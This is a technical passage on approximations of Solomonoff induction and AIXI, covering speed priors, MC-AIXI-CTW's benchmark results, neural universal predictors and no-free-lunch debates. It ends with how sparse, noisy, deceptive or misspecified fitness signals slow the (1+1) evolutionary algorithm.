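Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as one extra bit of length does. Suppose a 90-bit program prints the data after a billion steps and a 100-bit program prints the same data after a thousand. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. The variant gives the longer program about 977 times the weight of the shorter one. (Schmidhuber's original version uses weights of about 2^−2ℓ(p)/t(p, x), so every bit of length counts twice.)

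Dividing each program's weight by its running time makes the sum computable. The weights 2^−ℓ(p) add up to at most 1, so all programs that need more than T steps together contribute at most 1/T. Running the programs for T steps therefore gives the sum to within 1/T. Solomonoff's prior allows no such estimate, because a program that is still running may later contribute its full weight.

The predictions get only slightly worse, as long as the source of the data is quick to compute. For example, a 1,000-bit program might print the first n bits of a deterministic sequence in n² steps. After a million bits it has run for 10^12, or about 2^40, steps, so its weight is 2^−1,040, compared with 2^−1,000 under Solomonoff's prior. The upper bound on wrong guesses rises from 1,386 to about 1,442, and it keeps rising only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Filan and colleagues prove a bound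 of this kind for every source, deterministic or random, whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

The results on the time needed to compute predictions are much less encouraging. For n bits of data, the best method that Filan and colleagues found for the variant takes time doubly exponential in n, while Schmidhuber's original takes exponential time. They prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

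The two exponentials follow from the definitions. If the data have no pattern, S(x) may be as small as about 2^−n, so a useful estimate requires running programs for about 2^n steps. A program can read up to 2^n bits of its own code in that time, and there are about 2^(2^n) programs of that length. For n = 10, that is about 10^308 programs. The original prior avoids the second exponential because its extra factor of 2^−ℓ(p) makes very long programs negligible.

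If some program computes the sequence in polynomial time, computing the original prior also takes only polynomial time, but the straightforward method has a large constant factor. A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps contributes about 2^−2ℓ/t to the sum, and the search must continue until everything it has left out is small by comparison. That takes more than 2^2ℓ · t steps. For a 50-bit program, the factor 2^2ℓ is about 10^30, roughly the square of the factor in Levin search.

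Speed priors therefore make universal prediction computable, but it still takes too much computation to be practical, and they lose the guarantee for data whose source is slow to compute. For the original speed prior, Filan and colleagues proved good predictions only for deterministic sequences and left random ones as an open question. Their paper is purely theoretical. Schmidhuber mentions that in the 1990s, similar search methods, which drew programs' time limits at random, beat traditional methods, but only on toy problems.

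### Averaging over trees

Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, went further and gave up averaging over all programs. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, averages over prediction suffix trees, which are simple models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. In each tree, the agent follows the branch for the latest bit, 0 or 1, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. In an example from *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, the tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.3 if the latest bit is a 0 and the one before it is a 1. Branches can differ in length, so a tree can use more of the recent bits in some situations than in others.

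The probabilities come from counting. If a leaf has led to *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). With 3 zeros and 7 ones, this is 7.5/11, or about 68 percent.

Since nobody knows beforehand which tree fits the environment, the agent averages over all trees up to some depth D. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, then 5, 26 and 677 for the next three depths, and about 10^181 of depth at most 10, which is far too many to evaluate one by one.

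Context tree weighting, an algorithm from the 1990s, computes the average exactly in time proportional to D. It keeps one full tree with counts at every branching point, or node. Each node n stands for a particular run of recent bits, and n0 and n1 stand for the same run extended by one earlier bit. The algorithm stores a probability P(n) for all the bits that have followed that run:

P(n) = ½ · C(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

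C(n) is the probability that the counting rule gives to those bits if the context stops at n. The other term covers all trees that branch further at n. At the maximum depth, trees can't branch further, so P(n) equals C(n).

Multiplying two sums greatly reduces the computation. Suppose P(n0) and P(n1) are each an average over 26 smaller trees. Their product covers all 676 ways of combining one tree from each side, and adding C(n) includes the tree that stops at n, for a total of 677. One multiplication and one addition replace hundreds of separate calculations, and the number of trees covered roughly squares with each added level. For each new bit, the algorithm only has to update the D + 1 nodes on a single path through the tree, because the counts elsewhere don't change.

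The average also gives simpler trees more weight, as Solomonoff's does with shorter programs. Each decision to branch or stop halves a tree's weight, except at the maximum depth, where the tree has to stop. With a maximum depth of 3, a tree with three leaves, none of them at the maximum depth, takes five such decisions, so its weight is 1/32.

To use this in an agent, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* encodes actions and percepts as bits, adds the actions to the context without predicting them, and keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept. Learning from a percept takes no longer after a million cycles than after a hundred.

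### Sampling futures

AIXI's other expensive part is planning, which MC-AIXI-CTW does with Monte Carlo tree search. The agent simulates one possible future at a time. It picks an action, draws a percept at random from its learned model, and repeats this up to the horizon. It then adds up the reward along the way and stores the average for each action tried. Near the present, where it already has such averages, it picks the action with the highest value of

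V(ha) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha))

V(ha) is the average reward after action a with history h, m is the remaining horizon, and each reward lies between α and β. T(h) is the number of simulations that have reached this history, and T(ha) is the number that then took action a. The first term favours actions that have earned high rewards, and the second favours actions that have been simulated few times. The constant C sets the balance between them. Further into the future, where the agent has no averages yet, it chooses actions at random.

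With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that exhaustive planning would give, but far fewer are often enough. In the Pac-Man test described below, there are 4 actions, each percept takes 24 bits, and the horizon is 4 cycles, so an exhaustive planner would have to consider up to 2^104, or about 2 × 10^31, futures. The agent sampled 500 futures per decision while learning.

Veness and colleagues ran the agent on eight small problems and on Pac-Man, using an eight-core workstation. In the Tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold, and the agent can listen before opening one, for a small penalty. In Extended Tiger, it can hear the tiger only while sitting down but must stand up before opening a door. Kuhn poker is poker with three cards. The table shows the resources the agent used to reach optimal or near-optimal play, as reported in *A Monte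 Carlo AIXI Approximation*, and its average reward per cycle.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
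| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The problems use different reward scales, so the figures in the last column can't be compared across problems. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against the opponent used is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the agent reached it to within rounding. In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 2 and the opponent moves at random, so an agent that won every game in a little over three moves would average 0.60 per move. The agent matched or beat two rival learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they could be compared.

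Most of the success came from the learned model. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much cruder planner, which averages random futures after each possible first action, scores hardly changed on most problems. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97 because the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order.

Pac-Man was much harder, with a 17 × 17 maze, four ghosts and about 10^60 possible states. The agent does not know the maze's layout. Its 16-bit observations cover the walls around it, whether a ghost is in view in each direction, whether food is in view or nearby, and whether a power pill is active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its movements could also become erratic in long corridors with nothing in view. More experience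 and more simulations improved its play, though nobody knows the best possible score.

Restricting the agent's model to suffix trees limited its memory in Pac-Man. Each cycle of the game takes 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), and the trees used a context of about 96 bits. The model's memory therefore covered less than four cycles, too few to keep track of which parts of the maze the agent had already visited. Similarly, no suffix tree of limited depth can learn OOPS's first task, the rule "n ones, then n twos", for every n, because a long enough row of twos pushes the ones out of the context.

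The suffix-tree model, which takes less computation, also needs more data. A short program can state the rules of tic-tac-toe once for all positions, but a suffix tree has to collect separate counts for each context it distinguishes. The agent practised for half a million moves to beat an opponent who plays at random, which is a lot for such a weak opponent. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* acknowledges that the agent would need a prohibitive amount of experience in environments that require a large tree, and that expecting it to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic.

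The agent has guarantees within its class. If the environment follows fixed rules that depend only on a limited number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough, the total squared error of the agent's predictions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles. Designers can also enlarge the class step by step, because a weighted average of two such predictors is a predictor of the same kind and covers both their classes. But each addition takes more computation, and they have to decide which models to add.

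### Training a neural network in advance

All the methods described so far search or average when a new problem arrives. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, moved this work into the training of a neural network. They fed random bits to a universal machine as programs, stopped each program after a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. The penalty for each symbol was minus the logarithm of the probability the network had given it.

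This works in theory because Solomonoff's prior is defined as the distribution of a universal machine's output when it is fed random bits. The predictions with the lowest average penalty on such data are those of the prior, cut off at the chosen limits on program length, running time and output length. The network does not need to identify the program that produced a sequence. As the limits and the amount of data grow without bound, the best predictions approach those of universal induction. The proof assumes that the network can represent these predictions and that training finds them, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

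After training, a prediction takes one pass through the network, with no search over programs. But part of the exponential factor has moved into the training data. Random bits produce a particular 100-bit program only about once in 10^30 tries, so no training set will contain most programs of that length. The network has to generalise from shorter programs, and the theory does not establish how well it will do so with finite data. Drawing the programs from a better distribution produced 137 times as many interesting programs in the language that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, a reduction of about seven bits. They prove that the prior remains universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program keeps some chance of being drawn.

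One of their tests used data from randomly chosen suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, from trees up to 24 levels deep, larger networks did better than smaller ones. The largest Transformers and LSTMs, two standard types of network, matched the optimal predictor. So a network can learn to average over an enormous number of models without being given the algorithm, at least where a fast algorithm is known. Large Transformers trained on outputs of the universal machine also did well on other kinds of sequence, which suggests they learned something reusable. How close they came to universal induction is harder to establish, because nobody can compute its exact predictions for comparison.

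These networks only predict. Self-AIXI, a theoretical variant of AIXI, applies a similar idea to action by replacing planning with predictions of the agent's own behaviour.

### Small errors in training

A trained network will always be slightly worse than the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much this matters. Suppose the network's total penalty over a sequence is, on average over the training distribution, at most η bits above the lowest possible. For an environment with prior weight w, they prove that

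total squared error ≤ 1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

where 1.1 is a rounded constant and the errors on both possible symbols count. The first term is the familiar one from universal induction, but in the second the weight appears without a logarithm. Take a network with η = 0.001. In an environment whose shortest program has 20 bits, and whose weight is therefore about 2^−20, the first term is 20 and the second about 1,049. At 50 bits they are 50 and about 10^12. The factor 2^K, which costs an exact predictor only K bits of data, can multiply the errors of an approximate one.

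Li and Teng use a simple construction to show that the bound cannot be much improved. Suppose a beginning has probability 2^−20 under the universal prior but always occurs in one particular environment, and a predictor matches the ideal one except that it makes its next 1,048 predictions after that beginning by coin flip. This adds at most one bit of penalty per prediction, and only in about one in a million sequences, so the average total penalty rises by no more than 0.001 bits. But in the environment where the beginning always occurs, the predictor guesses at random 1,048 times in a row. For the universal prior, they prove that there are infinitely many environments in which a predictor with an equally small average error can do this badly.

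If environments are averaged in proportion to their prior weight, however, the extra squared error is at most 0.7η, which is less than a thousandth in this example. Li and Teng suggest that this gap between average and worst-case error helps explain why trained predictors, including large language models, can do very well on benchmarks and still fail badly on rare tasks. But their worst case is a predictor built to fail in one place, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such predictors. The paper is a recent preprint, and Li and Teng drafted its proofs with AI tools and then checked them themselves.

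Training on more examples of a rare but important kind of task reduces the danger. If such tasks make up a fraction λ of the training data, the second term for the average over those tasks becomes proportional to η/λ, however small their weight was before. If λ is 1 percent, the factor is 100 instead of 2^K. But somebody then has to choose which tasks matter, which universal induction was meant to make unnecessary. The choice of universal machine also matters. If training uses one machine and the test environments have weights based on another, Li and Teng's bound on the average error multiplies η by 4^c, where c is the largest difference in program length between the two machines. If c is 30 bits, that factor is about 10^18.

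## What does the overhead prove about universal induction?

People who argue about AIXI online mostly accept that its computable versions are impractical but disagree about what that implies. Critics regard AIXItl as brute-force search with a proof of optimality. Since brute force is almost never the best method for a real problem, they suspect that the proof depends on an odd idea of what a problem is. They are also unimpressed by the formula, because anyone can write a loop over every possibility without knowing how to solve the problem. One critic parodies this with a program that brings back the dead by running every possible brain. Others hold that efficiency is part of what "intelligence" means, because with unlimited computing power even a blind search finds every answer.

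Defenders reply that AIXI turned a vague question about general intelligence into a precise one about predicting sequences, so researchers can measure their progress. They also point out that people are generally intelligent without a computer the size of a galaxy. Defenders who work on the theory accept that AIXI stands outside its environment while a real agent is part of it, and that the original model does not cover agents that rewrite their own code. They also accept that Solomonoff induction ignores the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not had time to finish a calculation. They still think AIXI is worth studying as a limit for agents with finite computing power, and they consider many of the objections roughly correct but too informal to show exactly where the model fails.

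The critics are right that AIXItl goes through every proof and every policy within its limits. Hutter's theorem also compares it only with policies that use at most t steps per cycle, while AIXItl uses about t · 2^l. The theorem does not rule out that a policy allowed as many steps as AIXItl would do much better. But AIXItl can use what it finds out about its environment, although some critics claim it cannot. Many of the policies it considers are learning programs, and it can follow any of them that has the required proof.

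In the parody about the dead, a loop over all possible brains would eventually run the right one but could not recognise it, because the information about the dead person is gone. AIXI's formula, by contrast, tests each program against the observations so far, and it states that test for every computable environment at once. But even with a perfect test, a loop over all programs is still Levin search, so its running time keeps the factor of 2^l.

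The argument about efficiency is partly about what "efficiency" means. AIXI is a standard for how well an agent behaves, but it can't be a standard for how well an agent behaves per step of computation, because it has no running time.

### An upper bound for one construction

AIXItl is only one construction, so its running time of t · 2^l is an upper bound on the computation that general intelligence needs. Some critics conclude from the size of AIXItl's constant that general intelligence takes too much computation to be practical, but proving that would require a lower bound, meaning a number of steps that every possible method needs.

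An upper bound on the work a problem takes can be far higher than the work it actually needs. For example, a computer could sort 20 cards by trying every order until it finds the right one. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion orders a second this could take 77 years. Ordinary sorting methods need fewer than 100 comparisons. Someone who knew only the first method would have a correct upper bound but would greatly overestimate how hard sorting is.

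In Hutter's example of many possible actions and one reward, every agent fails at least about 2^K times in the worst case, so no agent can succeed quickly in every computable environment. This lower bound applies to people too. They manage because their problems usually provide some information along the way, so a lower bound for all environments does not carry over to the ones that matter to them.

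The example of people is also weaker evidence than defenders would like. It shows that a physical system of modest size can learn languages and prove theorems, but not that such a system can learn every computable environment, which is what the theorems about universal methods cover. People also start life with a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape, and the resources needed to run one brain don't include those used in that search. So broad competence in our world is feasible for a learner with that kind of preparation. Nobody knows how much of the preparation a designer could skip.

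### A short formula does not give a short predictor

Some defenders make the opposite mistake of concluding that general intelligence is simple and that the hard part is specialised human abilities such as vision and language. They reason that AIXI can be defined in one line and that a working approximation takes only a few hundred lines of code.

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a computable predictor could be both simple and very general. His assumptions favor the predictor. A predictor is any program that reads the bits so far and always returns a guess at the next one, with no limit on the time or data it uses. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one.

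Under these assumptions, he proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant that does not depend on n.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs an infinite sequence on which p is wrong every time. The first bit is the opposite of the guess p makes without any data, and each later bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. The sequence is computable because a program can produce it by running p and flipping each guess.

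If the predictor p has 500 bits and the flipping routine has 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 550 bits. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. To learn all sequences of up to 10,000 bits, a predictor would need more than 9,950 bits. A predictor that guesses at random still does no better than a coin flip, because the routine can estimate the probability of each guess and output the less likely bit.

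The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, because no program computes it and the flipping routine therefore has nothing to run. It does apply to AIXItl, whose program text is tiny, so if somebody used AIXItl as a predictor, it would be wrong every time on some sequence about as simple as itself.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in endless zeros, however long and irregular the beginning. The theorem rules out only simple predictors that learn *all* sequences up to a high complexity.

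The extra complexity also need not resemble knowledge of the world. Legg shows that a predictor slightly longer than n bits is enough, and almost all of its length encodes a single number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that keep printing for ever. After k bits of data, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts the next bit of one whose first k bits match the data. Once k is large enough, only programs that print for ever reach k + 1 bits, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits. No program can calculate h for every n, so the designer would have to supply it.

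Sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the n-th bit within 2^n steps for all n beyond some point. This includes any sequence a real computer could print at length. After n bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and copies the next bit from the first program whose output matches the data. It is simple and works for all of these sequences, but each guess takes about 2^(2n+2) steps, which is about 6 × 10^60 after only 100 bits of data.

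The original argument applies again when time is limited, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. If a predictor has a fixed time for each guess, flipping its guesses produces a sequence on which it is always wrong, and the program for that sequence is about as short as the predictor and takes about as long to run. So a predictor that learns every sequence whose program is within some length and running time must be either about as long as the longest of those programs or at least about as slow as the slowest. Levin search and AIXItl are short and slow. A trained network is fast but long, because it stores the results of its training in an enormous number of parameters. Legg's theorem does not establish how much time a longer program can save, and a practical learner does not need to learn every sequence. Still, AIXI's short formula is not evidence that a fast general learner would be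 simple to write down.

Legg also shows that there is a limit to what mathematics can prove about such predictors. For every consistent formal system that can express the claim, there is a threshold such that, for any n above it, no proof can show that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He expects the threshold to be around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine. If there were such a proof for a much larger n, a short program could search through all proofs, find it and print the predictor. This would describe the predictor in little more than log n bits, but a predictor that learns all these sequences needs about n bits. Legg concludes that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both results to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict its rewards. The limit doesn't directly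 prevent AIXItl from finding the proofs it needs, because they only have to establish that a policy's estimates are never too high.

### What a better language can do

Defenders also suggest that a clever choice of programming language would remove the constant. The relevant result is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that for every object x

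K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant c is the length of a translator, a program for U that reads programs written for V and runs them. Putting the translator in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for U that also produces x. The same translator works for every x, so c does not depend on x. The theorem also holds in the other direction, with a translator from U to V.

Translators between languages are short enough to matter little for prediction. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, estimate that programs for simple transformations and encodings take about 100 to 500 bits on a natural universal machine, and they call such constants relatively small. Another 500 bits raise Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error by only about 173, but they multiply the time for Levin search by about 3 × 10^150. In general, a translator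 of c bits increases the data a predictor needs by at most about c bits but can slow a search by a factor of 2^c, so calling a change of language an additive constant is misleading for search time, though correct for program length.

The suggestion is right that a better language can speed up a search by the same enormous factor. In the extreme case, a machine V could print the answer to a particular problem if its program starts with a 0, and run the rest of the program on U if it starts with a 1. V is still universal, and every program for U becomes only one bit longer. On V, Levin search finds the answer almost immediately. But whoever designs V must already have found the answer and built it in, so describing V on U takes at least about as many bits as describing the answer.

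Less extreme languages have the same limitation. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so in any language, fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A language can only make some answers short by leaving others long, so a good language for a field already contains knowledge of that field. Defenders who suggest a cleverly chosen language usually add that one has to know which language to use, which is the difficult part. In Schmidhuber's experiment with the Towers of Hanoi, the better language came partly from easier tasks and partly from instructions that he wrote himself.

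### No free lunch

If no language suits every problem, perhaps no search method does either. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a theorem that people often cite against all general-purpose methods. The theorem covers methods that search for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function on a finite set of points. Such a method evaluates one new point at a time, using all the earlier results to choose the next. Over all possible functions, weighted equally, every method has the same probability of producing any given series of values, so all methods have the same average score on any measure that depends only on the values found. Hill climbing, which moves towards higher neighbouring values, finds the highest point no faster on average than a method that moves downhill.

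An example with three points, A, B and C, shows why. If each has the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Suppose a search examines A and finds a 1. Four functions are still possible, and B is 1 in two of them and C is 1 in two, so the value at A gives no information about where to look next. The same is true for any number of points and values if every function is equally likely.

The no-free-lunch theorem has no direct bearing on AIXItl's factor of 2^l, because Wolpert and Macready count the distinct points a search examines and exclude running time. The theorem also depends on averaging uniformly over all functions, most of which are noise. There are 2^1000 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 1,000 points, and by the count above, fewer than one in 1,024 of them has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of its values.

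Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem. For a finite set of equally likely functions, all methods perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among its points always gives another function in the set. Only a negligible share of all possible sets have this property, and the classes of problem that people meet in practice are unlikely to. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of hills would produce something that does not look like a map of hills.

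AIXItl ranks its policies by their expected reward under the universal prior, which gives most of its weight to environments with some pattern. Critics who call AIXItl's optimality empty often assume that it applies only in environments where failed attempts reveal nothing about better ones, which would be true under a uniform average.

Lattimore and Hutter make this reply in detail for classification, where a learner sees some labelled examples and has to label the rest. Under a uniform average with two labels, every algorithm gets half of the unseen cases wrong. They object that this average makes evidence worthless, since a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They prove that some algorithm does better than chance if simpler rules are more likely. They call this first result "extremely weak", because it applies only when a fixed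 number of cases is left to label and the advantage may be tiny.

They get a stronger result for an algorithm that chooses the simplest rule consistent with the labelled examples. Suppose there are n cases, a small fraction θ of them have labels, and the true rule has complexity K given the cases. Apart from some constants, the share of errors on the remaining cases is then at most about

2K / (n · θ)

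With a million cases, labels for 10 percent of them and a 1,000-bit rule, this is 2 percent. The labelled cases have to be well spread, which a random choice normally ensures. In Lattimore and Hutter's own example, the cases are the sixteen strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. If the algorithm is given labels only for the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. The algorithm is not computable, so the result covers only the amount of data needed, not the computing time.

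In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) objects to arguments of this kind, saying that work which uses algorithmic information theory against the theorems simply assumes a particular prior. He writes that the uniform average was meant as a tool for comparing methods, not as a belief about the world. A method's performance depends on how closely it matches the distribution of problems it is applied to, and showing that the real distribution is not uniform does not show which method matches it.

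Wolpert compares two scientists who test several learning methods on data held back from training. One then uses the method with the fewest errors, and the other uses the method with the most. The two scientists do equally well when their results are averaged uniformly over all problems. Hardly anyone would copy the second scientist, so almost everyone already relies, without noticing, on an assumption about which problems occur. Wolpert adds that this assumption is very hard to state mathematically.

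Lattimore and Hutter agree that preferring simplicity is a bias, but they call it a universal one because it does not favour any particular kind of structure. So the disagreement is mostly about how much the simplicity prior assumes. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that it assumes very little. If some unknown program generated the function, they consider it more natural to treat all programs alike than all functions alike, which leads to the universal prior. This argument assumes that the world is computable, and it still requires choosing a machine.

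*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. This is also some practical evidence for preferring structure in general, though not for the exact weights of the universal prior. Wolpert is right that the reply rests on an assumption, but people make much the same assumption whenever they learn from experience. Under that assumption, the theorem no longer implies that all methods are equal.

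### Simplicity helps search less than prediction

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter also found that the simplicity prior is much less useful for search. They prove that some methods find the maximum faster than others under this prior if there are enough points. But they also prove that for every method, including those that no program can compute, the average number of points it has to examine still grows in proportion to the size of the search space.

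The cause is functions that are simple but hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 at every point except one, where it is 1. It can be described by giving the needle's position, which takes 40 bits plus a constant if there are 2^40 points, or about a trillion. A typical function with values of 0 and 1 on those points takes about a trillion bits. But if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every method examines about half a trillion points on average before finding it, because each 0 rules out only one position. Since these functions are so simple, the universal prior gives them, taken together, at least a fixed share of its weight, however large the search space.

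That share may be very small. Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating the result, and they estimate that the corresponding constant for a 100-bit search program is on the order of 2^−100. In practice, some methods can still be far better than others. But low Kolmogorov complexity does not make a function easy to optimise, even though it is enough to make a sequence easy to predict. For example, a predictor that outputs 0 everywhere is wrong about a needle function only at the one point the search has to find.

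## When does a reward or fitness signal stop a learner from converging?

A needle-in-a-haystack function is hard to search because its score is the same everywhere except at the answer. Reward and fitness signals can have other defects too, and some of them do much less damage than this one and some much more. Four kinds differ in their effect on the learner:

- A sparse signal is the same for almost everything the learner tries, so it gives no direction until the learner happens to succeed.
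- A noisy signal varies by chance from one trial to the next. It is right on average, so it does give a direction, but slowly.
- A deceptive signal rises as the learner moves away from the best solution, so it gives the wrong direction.
- A misspecified signal has its maximum in the wrong place. The learner may converge quickly, but on something the designer did not want.

A search converges when its behaviour settles on the candidate with the highest score. If there are finitely many candidates and the search always keeps some chance of trying each one, it will eventually converge. In practice, a signal stops such a search from converging by making it take longer than anyone can wait.

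### Searching for 40 bits

Suppose a learner has to find one particular string of 40 bits among 2^40 candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. In each trial it proposes a string and receives a score. Wegener (2000), in *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms*, calls this black-box optimisation. The learner has only the scores it has received, so it cannot tell whether a better string exists than the best it has found.

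The simplest evolutionary algorithm, called the (1+1) EA because it has one parent and one child, starts from a random string. In each trial it copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/40, which changes one bit on average. If the copy scores at least as high as the original, it replaces the original. The table shows roughly how many trials the algorithm needs under five different scores.

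| Score | Defect | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correct bits | none | 400 |
| A win or a loss, where the chance of winning is the share of correct bits | noisy | 23 million, with averaging |
| 1 for the exact string, 0 for all others | sparse | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| Number of wrong bits, but 80 for the exact string | deceptive | 1.2 × 10^64 |
| Number of bits that match a miscopied target | misspecified | 400, to reach the wrong string |

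When the score counts correct bits, the algorithm can always improve it by flipping one wrong bit. If k of the 40 bits are wrong, the chance that a single trial flips one of them and leaves the other 39 bits alone is at least k/(e · 40), where e is about 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most 109/k trials, which is about 5 trials when 20 bits are wrong, as in a typical random string, and 109 trials for the last bit. Starting from 20 wrong bits, these bounds add up to about 390 trials. For strings of n bits, the total grows like e · n · ln n, which is 401 for n = 40.

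A cleverer score would not help this algorithm much. Doerr, Johannsen and Winzen (2011) proved in *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* that, on every function with a single best string, it needs at least e · n · ln n trials, ignoring terms that become relatively small as n grows.

A different search could use the same score better by flipping one bit at a time and keeping the flips that raise the count, which takes at most 41 trials. *A New Framework for the Valuation of Algorithms for Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and colleagues, 2001) also considers a score in which each position is worth a different power of two. Written in binary, that score shows which bits are right, so one trial reveals the whole answer and the second trial can be the answer itself. The (1+1) EA doesn't benefit from this because it only checks which of two scores is higher.

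A search can be very slow even when some small change always improves the score. In a "long path" function, improvements lead the search along a single route of neighbouring strings, and the length of the route grows exponentially with n. Wegener describes functions of this kind that have no false peaks but still take the (1+1) EA exponential time. A 2001 report by Droste and colleagues shows that every possible search takes nearly exponential time in the worst case on the class of all functions without false peaks.

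### Reward only for the exact string

If only the exact string earns a reward, the score is the needle-in-a-haystack function again, and even the best search needs (2^40 + 1)/2 trials on average, or about 5.5 × 10^11. At a million trials a second, this takes about six days.

The (1+1) EA takes about three times as long as the best search because it keeps no record of the strings it has tried. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) gives its average as about 1.58 · 2^n trials. Repeating old strings at random would double the time of the best search. The other factor of 1.58 comes from the roughly 36 percent of copies in which no bit flips. If the algorithm skipped strings it had already tried, it would be as good as any other search on this problem.

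People who call a fitness function unrefinable may mean that it awards no partial credit near a solution, or that its designer cannot correct it after seeing the results. A score can have either fault without the other. For example, the designer of an exact-match reward might be free to replace it the next day, while a count of correct bits might be impossible to change once the learner is running.

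The effect of missing partial credit depends on how far from the solution the credit stops. *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2002) analyzes a score that counts correct bits until only k are wrong. All strings closer than that score very badly, except the exact solution, which has the highest score. The (1+1) EA soon reaches the edge of this gap and then has to flip the k remaining bits in one trial. In a 40-bit string, each bit flips with a probability of 1/40, so the expected wait is 40^k trials times a factor between 1 and e. This is about 4,200 trials for a gap of 2 bits and 250 million for a gap of 5. For a gap of 8 it is about 1.5 × 10^13, which is longer than the algorithm would take with no partial credit at all.

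Again, the same score may be much easier for a different search to optimize. Wegener and Thomas Jansen proved that an algorithm with crossover, which combines two parents, can cross such gaps quickly. Suppose two strings at the edge of a gap of 5 each have five wrong bits, all in different places, so that they disagree in ten positions. A child that takes each of those ten bits at random from either parent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But this works only if the population stays varied, and the proof covers only gaps up to about the logarithm of the string's length.

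### A score that leads away from the answer

The deceptive score in the table counts wrong bits, but gives the exact string 80 points, twice as many as any other string can earn. Researchers call such a function a trap. The (1+1) EA reaches the string with all 40 bits wrong about as quickly as it would find the right one if the score counted correct bits. From there, it rejects every string except the answer, because all the others score lower. It can escape only by flipping all 40 bits in a single trial, which has a probability of 1/40^40, so the average wait is 40^40, or about 1.2 × 10^64, trials.

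The algorithm is very unlikely to find the answer before it reaches the false peak. A typical random string has 20 wrong bits, and the chance of flipping exactly those in one trial is less than 1 in 10^32. Each step towards the peak increases the number of wrong bits, which makes the chance even smaller.

Droste and colleagues also proved that no score can be worse than this for the (1+1) EA. The next copy of any string is the answer if every wrong bit flips and every right bit stays. Each bit flips with probability 1/40 and stays with probability 39/40, so the chance of producing the answer is always at least 1/40^40. The average wait is therefore at most 40^40 trials, whatever the score.

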